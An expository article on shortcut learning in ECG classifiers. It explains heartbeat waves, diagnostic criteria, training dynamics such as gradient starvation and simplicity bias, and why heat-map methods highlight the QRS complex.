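# Shortcut learning in medical signal classifiers: why ECG networks rely on dominant waveforms such as the QRS complex

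## The waves of an ECG and what counts as a shortcut

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as voltage over time. Electrodes on the chest and limbs pick up the signal, and the standard recording shows it in twelve leads, each a different view, usually for ten seconds. Physicians have used ECGs for more than a century to diagnose rhythm disorders, conduction faults and heart attacks. Neural networks now do some of this work. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* (Gerlt, Chaudhary and Olafiranye, 2026) reports that deep networks classify heart rhythms about as well as cardiologists do, at least on test recordings from the developers' own collections.

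A high score does not show how a network reaches its answers. The network may be shortcut learning, which means relying on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. In ECG work, researchers mainly suspect networks of relying on the QRS complex, the tall, sharp spike in the middle of every heartbeat. Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on the diagnosis, because for some conditions the QRS complex is where a physician would look.

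### One heartbeat

A normal beat starts in the sinoatrial node, a small patch of tissue in the right atrium whose own activity is too faint to register on the skin. The impulse spreads across the atria, the heart's upper chambers, and produces the low, rounded P wave. It then slows as it passes through the atrioventricular (AV) node, and the tracing returns to its baseline. Next the ventricles, the large lower chambers, activate almost all at once and produce the QRS complex. Q is the initial downward deflection, R the upward peak and S the downward deflection after it, though not every lead shows all three. The nearly flat ST segment follows, while the ventricles remain activated. The broader T wave marks their electrical recovery, or repolarisation.

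Three intervals matter as much as the waves. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, the QT interval from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, and the RR interval from one R peak to the next.

In *Normal limits of the electrocardiogram derived from a large database*, Palhares, Marcolino and colleagues (2017) measured 486,014 ECGs from apparently healthy Brazilian primary care patients. The durations of the P wave and of the PR, QRS and QT intervals below are their medians for men in their forties, with the 2nd and 98th percentiles in brackets. The heights of the R peak and T wave are medians in lead V5, on the left side of the chest, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets. They come from the 8,939 participants whose ECGs Hicks, Isaksen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram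 analysis*, used to train a network. *Are ECG changes in heart-healthy individuals of various ages* gives 0.25 mV as the upper limit of normal for the height of the P wave.

| Part of the beat | What it reflects | Duration | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| P wave | Activation of the atria | 110 ms (84–136) | below 0.25 mV |
| PR interval | Passage from atria to ventricles | 152 ms (112–204) | |
| QRS complex | Activation of the ventricles | 94 ms (78–114) | R peak 1.38 mV (0.70–2.43) |
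| ST segment | Ventricles still activated | about 80 ms | close to baseline |
| T wave | Recovery of the ventricles | roughly 200 ms | 0.35 mV (0.12–0.70) |
| QT interval | Activation and recovery together | 396 ms (336–460) | |

In lead V5, the R peak is typically four times as tall as the T wave and more than five times as tall as the largest normal P wave. At 64 beats per minute, the median heart rate in the study by Hicks and colleagues, one beat lasts about 940 ms and the QRS complex takes up only a tenth of it.

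### The signs of five diagnoses

Atrial fibrillation (AF) is a rhythm disorder in which the atria activate in a disorganised way. Gerlt and colleagues list its criteria: P waves are absent, small irregular fibrillatory waves run along the baseline, the RR intervals are irregular, and the QRS complexes are narrow. The shape of the QRS complex is therefore mostly normal in AF, but its timing and the low-voltage activity between beats change.

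In first-degree AV block, the impulse takes too long to get from the atria to the ventricles. This shows on the ECG as a long PR interval, while the QRS complex can look entirely normal. The usual limit for the PR interval is 200 ms, but it is not sharp. Hicks and colleagues set theirs at 220 ms, and in the Brazilian data the 98th percentile for healthy men rises from 204 ms in their forties to 246 ms in their eighties.

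Left bundle branch block, by contrast, widens the QRS complex, because the conduction path to the left ventricle fails and the impulse has to spread more slowly through the muscle. American cardiology societies require a QRS duration of at least 120 ms and a broad, notched or slurred R wave in the leads that face the left ventricle, as *Cardiac resynchronization considerations in left bundle branch block* explains. They also look for absent Q waves and changes in the ST segment and T wave. The Brazilian guideline, *III SBC Guidelines on the Analysis and Issuance of Electrocardiographic Reports*, calls the wide QRS complex an essential condition.

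Myocardial infarction, the death of heart muscle for lack of blood, can show in both the QRS complex and the ST segment. *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)* (Mills, Newby and colleagues, 2026) gives the current international criteria. For the type that calls for immediate reopening of an artery, the criterion is new elevation of the ST segment, measured where the QRS complex ends, in at least two neighbouring leads. The threshold is 1 mm on the paper tracing (0.1 mV) in most leads, but in leads V2 and V3 it is 2.5 mm for men under 40, 2 mm for older men and 1.5 mm for women. Patients who arrive late more often show pathological Q waves, which last at least 40 ms or are at least a quarter as deep as the R wave is tall. A Q wave is part of the QRS complex, so a network that looks there for an old infarction may be doing what a cardiologist does. Mills and colleagues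 note that the ECG is often normal or not diagnostic, and the diagnosis then depends on a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases.

Long QT syndrome is a disorder of repolarisation whose main sign is a prolonged QT interval. Because the interval shortens as the heart speeds up, physicians correct it for heart rate. Bazett's formula, the best-known correction, divides the QT interval by the square root of the RR interval in seconds. A measured QT interval of 400 ms stays at 400 ms at 60 beats per minute but is corrected to 490 ms at 90. Gerlt and colleagues describe a network that detected corrected intervals of 500 ms or more, a clinically relevant prolongation. The abnormality lies in the T wave and its timing, but measuring the QT interval requires finding the start of the QRS complex, and correcting it also requires the R peaks.

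### Training and scoring a classifier

A typical ECG network is trained on recordings labelled with their diagnoses, without the criteria a physician would use, so it has to learn its own way of predicting the diagnosis from the recording. In *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024) used PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ECGs from 18,869 patients. They divided it into ten parts, trained on eight, and kept one for choosing a model and one for the final test. Each input was 2.5 seconds of all twelve leads, with 100 voltage values per second in each lead. For each of 23 diagnostic categories, the network produced a number *p* between 0 and 1.

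Training compares *p* with the label *y*, which is 1 if the patient has the diagnosis and 0 if not, through a penalty called binary cross-entropy:

L = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

For a patient with the diagnosis, the penalty is about 0.11 if the network outputs 0.9 and 2.30 if it outputs 0.1. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Because the penalty depends only on the output and the label, a network that detects AF from missing P waves and one that detects it from a coincidental pattern in the data receive the same penalty if their outputs match.

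The usual scores also don't measure which features of the signal a model relies on. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. Both depend on the threshold above which an output counts as positive. The AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) cites a network that detects a weakly pumping left ventricle with an AUROC of 0.93, a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7%.

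The F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, F1 depends on how common the condition is. With the same sensitivity and specificity, if 500 of 1,000 hypothetical patients have a weak ventricle, precision is 86% and F1 is 0.86. If only 50 have one, the model finds 43 of them and wrongly flags 136 others, so precision drops to 24% and F1 to 0.38. F1 scores from two collections of ECGs are therefore hard to compare.

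### What counts as a shortcut

The standard definition of a shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which groups the rules a network might learn by the data they work on. An overfitted rule works on the training data but fails on new examples from the same distribution. A shortcut also works on those new examples but fails when the distribution changes, and the feature it relies on is called a shortcut feature. The intended solution still works when the distribution changes.

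Their demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. A small network trained on these pictures easily classifies new ones with the same arrangement, but does no better than chance when the shapes swap positions, because it learned position rather than shape. At least three rules would have solved the original task: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Testing the network only on pictures with the original arrangement could not have shown which rule it had learned.

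Gerlt and colleagues give a hypothetical cardiac equivalent. If many of the AF recordings in a training set happen to have a heart rate near 88 beats per minute, a network may treat that rate as the sign of AF and then miss patients whose AF is faster or slower. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) reports an experiment on one-dimensional signals, though not on ECGs. It added a spike at a single point to every training example of one class in GunPoint, a small benchmark of hand movements. A standard deep network trained on the altered data relied on the spike and neglected the form of the movement.

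The resemblance to an ECG is only partial. The experimenters' spike occurred in only one class, whereas healthy and sick hearts alike produce a QRS complex with nearly every beat, so its presence alone cannot separate the classes. If a network uses the QRS complex as a shortcut, it must rely on some property of the complex, such as its width, height, shape or timing, that is correlated with the diagnosis in the training data.

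A drop in accuracy on new patients is also not enough to show that a model relies on a shortcut. Gerlt and colleagues report that a network for finding hidden AF in ECGs with a normal rhythm reached an AUROC of 0.87 at the hospital that developed it and about 0.62 in one population study. A shortcut could cause such a drop, but so could a healthier group of patients, in whom the condition is milder and harder to detect by any means. Under the definition, identifying a shortcut requires cases in which the feature occurs without the condition or the condition occurs without the feature.

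### Four reasons to use the QRS complex

A heat map shows how strongly each point of the signal influenced the network's output. If it highlights the QRS complex, four explanations are possible, and we cannot distinguish between them from the heat map alone.

The QRS complex may itself be the diagnostic sign. A network has to use it to detect left bundle branch block. The same is partly true of old infarctions, because the Q waves they can leave are part of the QRS complex.

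The QRS complex may also provide timing. The R peaks are the easiest points from which to measure the rhythm, and a network that recognises AF by irregular RR intervals needs to locate them even if it ignores their shape. Within a single beat, the QRS complex marks the end of the PR interval and the start of the QT interval. Hicks and colleagues trained a network to measure the QT interval and then blanked out one wave at a time. Its average error was 3 ms on intact beats, 47 ms without the T wave and 32 ms without the QRS complex. These larger errors would be expected, because each of the two waves contains one end of the QT interval, and they are not evidence of a shortcut. A network can still use timing as a shortcut, as the imaginary network that equates AF with 88 beats per minute does when it gets the heart rate from the R peaks.

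A network takes a shortcut when it uses the QRS complex in place of a sign elsewhere in the ECG, or as evidence of a condition that merely tends to accompany it. Detection of a weak left ventricle may be an example. Left bundle branch block, which widens the QRS complex, often occurs with a weak ventricle, but many patients with the block have a ventricle that pumps well enough. *Deep Learning Model Using Transfer Learning for Detecting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* quotes results from Harmon and colleagues, whose network had an AUROC of 0.903 overall and 0.791 among patients with the block. Specificity in this group was 0.364, so the network wrongly flagged nearly two thirds of those whose ventricles were not weak. A model that treated a wide QRS complex as a mark of the disease would make the same kind of error. This cannot be the whole explanation, since a model relying only on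 the wide complex would struggle to rank patients who all have one, and 0.791 is well above chance. The block also distorts the ST segment and T wave, which may hide other signs the network uses.

Finally, the QRS complex may contain a real sign of disease that physicians do not know. Geirhos and colleagues allow for this, noting that in medicine one may want a model to outperform humans, in which case it is not a fault for the model to use a different rule. Cardiologists can hardly tell a patient's sex from an ECG, yet the network of Hicks and colleagues did so with 89% accuracy. Accuracy was only 62% once they blanked out the QRS complex. A simple statistical model that used the duration of the complex and the heights and timing of its R and S waves reached 73%, so these familiar measurements account for some of the information, but apparently not all of it.

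In *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026) make a case for sudden cardiac death similar to the one for sex. They trained a network on Swedish ECGs linked to death certificates and used a second network to draw a riskier version of a given heartbeat. In lead aVL, the end of the R wave became slurred, a feature they had not found in the literature. When measured directly, this slurring predicted sudden cardiac death in Sweden even after they adjusted for QRS duration and other standard measurements. It was also predictive in American data. In a smaller Taiwanese sample, the association was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. They propose that diffuse scarring scatters the electrical wave, but this mechanism remains speculative.

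An unknown sign of disease and a shortcut look the same at first, because in both cases the model performs well using a part of the signal that textbooks give no reason to use. If the result is replicated in another country, it is less likely to be an accident of one hospital's data, but it could still depend on a correlation that holds in every country, as the one between bundle branch block and weak ventricles probably does. To distinguish a sign from a shortcut, researchers need patients who have the QRS feature without the disease and patients who have the disease without the feature.

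## Why training favours the QRS complex

The cross-entropy penalty does not depend on which wave a network uses, so a preference for the QRS complex must come from the recordings, the labels, or the order in which gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, learns features. The complex is useful to a network because it is large, it recurs with every beat, noise rarely hides it, and many of the diagnosed conditions change it. Once a network fits the training labels with such a feature, it gains little by learning another. Most of the theory rests on synthetic data and on images, so applying it to ECGs requires some inference.

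### Large features grow faster

A small invented classifier makes the effect of amplitude easy to calculate. It receives two features per patient, and half of the patients have the diagnosis. The large feature is either +1 or −1, and its sign agrees with the label in 90% of patients. The small feature is either +0.15 or −0.15, and its sign agrees with the label in 98%. The ratio of their sizes is about the same as that of the median R peak in lead V5 to a P wave of 0.2 mV.

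The classifier is a logistic model, which multiplies each feature *x* by a weight *w*, adds the two products and converts the sum *z* into a probability. With the label *y* written as +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0, the cross-entropy penalty for one patient becomes

L = log(1 + e^(−*yz*)), where *z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

Gradient descent changes each weight at a rate proportional to the average of *q* × *y* × *x* over all patients. Here *q* = 1/(1 + e^(*yz*)) is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong answer. If both weights start at zero, *q* is ½ for everyone. For a feature of amplitude *a* that agrees with the label in a share *p* of patients, *yx* is +*a* in that share and −*a* in the rest, so the average is *a*(2*p* − 1)/2. The feature's contribution to the output has the size *w* × *a*, which brings in the amplitude a second time:

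initial growth of the contribution ∝ *a*² × (2*p* − 1)

This gives 0.80 for the large feature and 0.0216 for the small one, so the less reliable feature starts about 37 times faster.

The calculation only concerns how fast the model learns each feature. The loss of a logistic model is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a worse local minimum, and a model trained to convergence would use both features. If the two features make their errors independently, their contributions settle at log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the large feature and log(0.98/0.02) = 3.89 for the small one. The model then follows the small feature whenever the two disagree. Reaching this point takes a long time because the small feature's weight has to grow to 26. With small steps of constant size, the small feature's contribution overtakes the large feature's when both are near 1.5, and it takes roughly 65 times as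 long to reach that value as the large feature's did. If training stops before then, the model is right in 90% of cases instead of 98%.

Some common training practices change these numbers. Weight decay, an extra penalty on large weights, makes part of the small feature's disadvantage permanent, because that feature needs a weight of 26 and the large one needs only 2.2. The Adam algorithm divides each weight's step by a running measure of its recent gradients, so both weights start changing at about the same speed and the large feature's head start shrinks from 37 to about 7. Scaling each recording to a common range does not help the P wave, because it leaves the ratio between the waves unchanged.

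A real wave consists of many voltages, so *a*² corresponds to its energy, the sum of the squared voltages. *SQI Quality Evaluation Mechanism of Single-Lead ECG Signal* states as background, without a measurement, that the QRS complex contains about 99% of an ECG's energy. The medians in the previous section suggest a share nearer 80% for lead V5, if we treat the R wave as a triangle and the P and T waves as half-cycles of a sine.

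For a diagnosis, however, the size of the accompanying change matters, not the height of the wave. Large waves have an advantage here too, since a change of only 10% in the median R peak is 0.14 mV, almost as much as the loss of an entire P wave.

### A network that fills in missing heartbeats

*Classification and Self-Supervised Regression of Arrhythmic ECG Signals Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grabowski, Głomb and colleagues, 2022) offers fairly direct evidence from ECGs. The researchers took nearly 100,000 ten-second excerpts from the single-lead recordings of 45 patients in the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, set 100 of the 3,600 voltages in each excerpt to zero, and trained networks to predict the missing stretch from the rest. For the test, they placed the gap around an R peak, with small shifts to either side. In most cases the typical error was below 20% of the range of the missing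 signal. The networks mainly reproduced the QRS complex and were less precise on the P and T waves.

Grabowski and colleagues suggest that this may be due to amplitude, because an error in the R wave generates much more feedback during training than an error in the P wave. They scaled every excerpt to run from −1 to 1 and used a loss equal to half the squared error for errors smaller than 1. If a network draws a flat baseline through a peak of height 1, the loss at the tip is 0.5. For a P wave of height 0.15, the loss is 0.011, about 44 times smaller.

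The result is tentative because it comes from inspecting plots, since the study gives no separate error for each wave, and because some test excerpts may overlap with the training data. The gap lasted only 0.28 seconds. By the medians for healthy men in the previous section, a gap of that length centred on the R peak covers about half of the P wave and hardly any of the T wave. Amplitude directly affects a reconstruction penalty, which compares voltages, but not a classifier's penalty. The study supports the idea that amplitude affects what a network learns first, but it does not show whether classifiers neglect the P wave.

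*Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (Farndale, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar bias in image networks that train without labels by matching two altered copies of the same image. These networks learn features that vary more than the alterations do, and they tend to lose subtle features that vary less, even when those would be useful later. Training without labels therefore does not remove the disadvantage of a small feature, although some forms of pretraining may reduce it.

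### Repetition and noise

Repetition favours the QRS complex over intermittent signs, such as a single premature beat, and over P waves in datasets where many patients lack them. In the data of Grabowski and colleagues, a ten-second recording typically contains 10 to 15 beats, and a standard ECG shows each beat in twelve leads. Convolutional networks slide the same small filters along the whole recording, so every QRS complex adds to the gradient of the same weights. In a normal rhythm, the P and T waves recur just as often, so repetition gives the QRS complex no advantage over them.

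*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) analyses a simple case of this kind, in which every example contains one feature and only a share λ also contains a second. The second feature starts at a disadvantage because fewer examples contribute to its gradient. This disadvantage grows as the network learns to classify many of those examples correctly by the common feature, which leaves a smaller error to learn from. The paper introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect.

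Noise also hides low waves more easily than high ones. Breathing makes the baseline of an ECG wander, and muscle activity adds fast ripples. *SQI Quality Evaluation Mechanism of Single-Lead ECG Signal* describes the QRS complex as the most stable part of the beat. According to *Initial Study Using Electrocardiogram for Authentication and Identification*, computer programs identify it before any other wave because it is the largest.

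Noise also changes which feature better predicts the label. Suppose both features in the invented classifier carry random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. The sign of the small feature is then correct only 84% of the time, and its agreement with the label drops from 98% to 83%. The large feature's agreement stays at 90%, so preferring it is the best choice under these conditions and there is no bias to correct. If the network averages the small feature over ten beats with independent noise, its agreement recovers to about 98%. A network may therefore neglect P waves because they are unreadable in the recordings or because it has not learned to combine them across beats, and only the second is a fault of training.

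### Labels that involve the QRS complex

Measuring the QRS complex helps a network identify many diagnoses. Grabowski and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,000 excerpts in 17 classes. Eleven of these classes, which make up 473 of the excerpts, typically involve an abnormal QRS shape in at least some beats. They include premature ventricular beats, both bundle branch blocks and pacemaker rhythm. Most of the other classes, including atrial fibrillation and second-degree heart block, change the timing of the complexes. These counts are based on how the conditions are defined, not on a measured correlation, so they give only a rough idea of how often the complex is useful.

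All outputs of such a network usually share its early filters. The labels for every condition that widens the QRS complex help train a filter that responds to wide complexes, and the outputs for other conditions can then use that filter too. A wide QRS complex, which is a valid sign of bundle branch block, can therefore become a shortcut for detecting a weak left ventricle.

The classifier's errors fit this account but do not prove it. Over 24 training runs, it recognised 451 of 456 test excerpts with left bundle branch block. It recognised only 160 of 288 with atrial premature beats, which come early and have an unusual P wave, and classed another 96 as normal rhythm. However, all the excerpts with left bundle branch block came from three patients, so the classifier may have learned features of those patients along with the disease.

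### When one feature already fits the labels

The penalty also changes during training. Every weight's growth depends on *q*, the probability the model gives to the wrong answer, and *q* shrinks as the model improves. In the invented classifier without noise, suppose the model has fully learned the large feature and nothing else. Then *q* is 0.1 for the 90% of patients whom this feature classifies correctly and 0.9 for the rest, an average of 0.18. Because *q* started at 0.5, the small feature now grows at 36% of its original speed. If the large feature agreed with the label in 99% of patients, the speed would drop to 4% of the original.

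Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, show a severe case with two classes of points in a plane. Their network had 500 hidden units, easily enough to use both coordinates. When the classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, it learned a curved boundary that depended on both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly to open a narrow gap, so the horizontal coordinate alone could separate the classes. The network now ignored the vertical coordinate and drew its boundary very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay and Adam did not restore the curved boundary.

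Their formal definition concerns the end of training. Each feature *i* has a strength *s*ᵢ, which depends on the data and the network, and the trained network has a response *z*ᵢ* to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

d*z*₂* / d(*s*₁²) < 0

which means that making feature 1 stronger weakens the final response to feature 2. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens for two features of unequal strength that are coupled through the training examples. The proof covers very wide networks that behave almost linearly in their weights, trained with cross-entropy and weight decay. They also note a benefit: if the dominant feature works equally well on new patients, starvation keeps the network from fitting weaker features that are mostly noise.

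A QRS feature seldom predicts a diagnosis perfectly. The patients it gets wrong keep a large *q*, which should push the network towards other signs, but an experiment by Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, suggests that this push can fail. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to use easily learned features and neglect harder ones. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's difficulty by counting the straight pieces that a decision boundary needs. A feature that is low in one class and high in the other needs one piece, while a feature whose values alternate between the classes in seven bands needs six.

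In one experiment, networks could learn from one simple feature that predicted 95% of the labels and many seven-band features that each predicted all of them. Networks trained on the seven-band features alone reached 100% accuracy on new examples. When the simple feature was included, accuracy fell to between 94% and 95%. Shuffling the simple feature among the test examples reduced accuracy to chance, so the networks relied on that feature alone. Tuning the learning rate, batch size and other settings did not help.

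The same networks reached 98% to 99.9% accuracy on the training data. The simple feature alone cannot explain that accuracy, so if the networks ignored the seven-band features, they must have memorised most of the remaining examples. This would explain why the exceptions did not force them to learn a better rule. ECG networks can also memorise examples, so a few hundred patients whose QRS complexes suggest the wrong label may not be enough to make a network learn to use P waves.

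Shah and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer relies almost entirely on a one-piece feature when a three-band feature is equally predictive. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later gave a rigorous general definition of this bias for such networks in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. Counting boundary pieces works for a feature that is a single number, but a wave that can occur anywhere in a recording is hard to reduce to one. It is therefore hard to use this count to class a wide QRS complex as simple and a missing P wave as complex, even though a network has to look for the P wave in the right place before each QRS complex.

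### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a feature that earlier accounts had mixed. Predictivity is how often the feature indicates the right label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature, and increasing the feature's amplitude is one way to raise it. The researchers built data sets in which they could set each property independently. The core feature indicated the right label in 90% of cases, while the shortcut feature did so less often but had a greater amplitude.

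Because the two features were correlated, even a statistically optimal classifier would have used the shortcut to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's. The same standard makes sense for ECGs. A network that uses the QRS complex to detect AF is biased only if it relies on the complex more than an optimal classifier would.

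When the shortcut's amplitude was large enough, networks relied on it even though it was less predictive than the core feature. Deeper networks showed a stronger bias on a data set where the shortcut was right in 85% of cases and 64 times as large as the core feature. That ratio is far larger than any in an ECG, where an R peak is perhaps seven times as high as a P wave. In a second experiment, though, an image network called ResNet-18 classified pictures of a circle and a square by their colours, and it relied more on the larger shape, which was less predictive, when the size ratio was only 4. The QRS complex has no such advantage in duration, since it lasts about as long as the P wave and half as long as the T wave, so its availability has to come from its height.

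Linear models showed little bias, and the mathematics explains why the logistic example above ends well while a neural network may not. Hermann and colleagues compare how strongly a trained network's predictions depend on each of two features. For a linear network the difference is exactly zero, whatever the amplitudes. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, the difference has the same sign as

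*a*₁²μ₁² − *a*₂²μ₂²

where *a* is the amplitude of a feature and μ is the distance between a class average and the midpoint between the classes, in standard deviations. A feature that is right in 90% of cases has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right in 98% has a μ of 2.05. The more reliable feature therefore dominates only if its amplitude is at least 62% of the other's. At 15%, the product *a*μ is four times greater for the less reliable feature, so the network depends mostly on that one even after training. The result relies on approximations, including a very wide network and classes with little spread, and the figure of 62% is better taken as an illustration than as a threshold for ECGs.

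### The frequency explanation

Xu, Gao and colleagues report in *Masked Autoencoders that Feel the Heart* (2025) that a network trained on labels concentrates on the QRS complex in AF. They call QRS complexes and regular rhythms low-frequency features and P and T waves high-frequency ones, and argue that networks trained on labels overfit the low frequencies. This seems to fit an earlier finding by Rahaman and colleagues, described in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), that networks learn low-frequency functions before high-frequency ones.

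Measured spectra contradict the labels for the individual waves. The standard reference is *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* (Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues, 2007), a joint statement of three American cardiology societies. It gives a fundamental frequency of about 10 Hz for the QRS complex and 1 to 2 Hz for the T wave. *Clinical Usefulness Of ECG Frequency Spectrum Analysis* (Harvey, Grove and colleagues, 2005) reports that QRS power in patients peaked between 4 and 12 Hz. *Initial Study Using Electrocardiogram for Authentication and Identification*, *Advanced Bioelectrical Signal Processing Methods* and *A Proof-of-Concept Study*, which describes a detector for P and T waves, give figures for the P wave.

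| Source | P wave | QRS complex | T wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kligfield and colleagues | | about 10 Hz | 1–2 Hz |
| Harvey and colleagues | | peak at 4–12 Hz, nearly all below 30 Hz | |
| *Advanced Bioelectrical Signal Processing Methods* | up to 5 Hz | 10–20 Hz | 0.5–7 Hz |
| *Initial Study Using Electrocardiogram for Authentication and Identification* | below 10–15 Hz | mainly 10–50 Hz | |
| *A Proof-of-Concept Study* | 0.5–10 Hz | | 0.5–10 Hz |

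The frequency ranges overlap and the sources define them differently, but none of them places the P or T wave above the QRS complex, as one would expect when the QRS complex is a sharp spike and the other two waves are rounded. Xu and colleagues' claim about rhythm is better supported. At 64 beats per minute the complexes recur about once a second, so their timing is a slow pattern even though each complex is fast.

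If networks preferred slow components of the signal, they should learn the P and T waves before the shape of the QRS complex. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) examined a network that sorted single heartbeats into five classes with 95.3% accuracy, and calculated how much each frequency contributed to its decisions. In 44.3% of the test beats, the largest contribution came from 0 Hz, which is the average voltage of the beat. For one normal beat, a map of contributions over time highlighted the QRS complex, while the analysis by frequency assigned much of the decision to this average. So a network can favour the lowest frequency in an ECG, but here that meant relying on the average level of the signal rather than on the QRS complex.

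The finding of Rahaman and colleagues concerns the frequency of the function that the network computes, not the number of cycles per second in the ECG. The output of a low-frequency function changes slowly as the input changes. In the invented classifier, a rule based on the large feature can move from "healthy" to "ill" over a difference of 2 in the input, whereas a rule based on the small feature must do so over a difference of 0.3. The second rule is nearly seven times as steep, so a bias towards gradual functions would make the network learn it later. Understood in this way, the frequency result favours the QRS complex because of its large amplitude, despite its high-frequency content.

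## What heat maps of an ECG can and cannot show

There are theoretical reasons to expect ECG networks to rely on the QRS complex, but only tests on trained networks can establish whether they do. Researchers often start with a heat map, which colours each voltage in the ECG by the score an attribution method gives it. Some of these methods give tall waves higher scores whatever the network has learned, so a bright QRS complex may be partly due to the method.

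### Five ways to score a voltage

All five methods start from the score *S*(*x*) that a trained network gives to one diagnosis for the ECG *x*. The simplest, called saliency, is the gradient of that score with respect to each voltage *x*ᵢ:

*M*ᵢ(*x*) = ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ

The gradient measures how much the score would change if one voltage in the ECG rose very slightly. Many heat maps show only its absolute value. Because the gradient describes tiny changes, it can miss a feature that determines the decision. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 if the input were 0. Similarly, a network whose score for left bundle branch block is already near its maximum could have a small gradient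 at the wide QRS complex that produced that score.

Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the voltage itself:

*x*ᵢ × ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ

In a linear model, this product is exactly what each voltage adds to the score.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues propose as a remedy for flat regions, compares the ECG with a baseline input *x*′, such as a flat line. The method moves in small steps from the baseline to the ECG, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies this average by the difference in voltage:

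IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

In the example above, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. Multiplying the average gradient, ½, by the change in input, 2, gives 1, the full change in the output. Likewise, for any network that is differentiable almost everywhere, the scores of all the voltages add up to *S*(*x*) − *S*(*x*′).

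SmoothGrad deals with a different problem, which is that gradients can fluctuate sharply between inputs that look identical. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, add random noise to the input, compute a saliency map for each of *n* noisy copies, and average the maps:

*M̂*ᵢ(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σⱼ *M*ᵢ(*x* + *g*ⱼ), where the noise *g*ⱼ has standard deviation σ

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" describes a method that averages the heat maps of many copies of an input, each with random noise added. For photographs, the best maps came from noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the input's range, and using more than 50 copies made little difference. On an ECG lead whose voltages span 1.5 mV, the same setting would mean noise of 0.15 to 0.3 mV, which is as large as a P wave and may hide the smallest waves in the copies.

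Grad-CAM works on the output of a late convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first compute a weight for each filter *k* in that layer, by averaging the gradient of the score over all *Z* positions *t* of the filter's output *A*ₖ. They then add up the weighted outputs and set negative sums to zero:

αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σₜ ∂*S*/∂*A*ₖ(*t*)

map(*t*) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ₖ(*t*))

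Software then stretches the map to the length of the recording, but the map remains coarse because late layers have few positions. It also shows only evidence for the diagnosis, because negative sums are set to zero.

### Why tall waves light up

Multiplying by the voltage has a side effect in ECGs, which a network with only two inputs can illustrate. Suppose it reads the voltage at the R peak and at the top of the P wave, and computes a score for normal rhythm:

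*S* = 2*x*_R + 2*x*_P

For a patient with an R peak of 1.0 mV and a P wave of 0.1 mV, saliency is 2 at both points. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the voltage, which gives 2.0 at the R peak and 0.2 at the P wave. The R peak therefore looks ten times as important, even though a rise of 0.01 mV at either point would change the score by the same amount. To look equally bright, the P wave would need a gradient ten times the R peak's.

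The larger number is correct, since the score would fall by 2.0 if the R peak were flat. But nearly every patient has an R peak, and a diagnosis depends on what differs between patients. If the next patient has atrial fibrillation, with the same R peak and no P wave, the score drops from 2.2 to 2.0 entirely because of the missing P wave. Gradient × input still assigns 2.0 to the R peak, but it assigns zero to the missing P wave because the voltage is zero where the P wave would be. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same effect in images, where the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background if black has the value 0. A gradient × input map therefore cannot show that a network relies on the absence of a P wave, at least where the tracing is flat.

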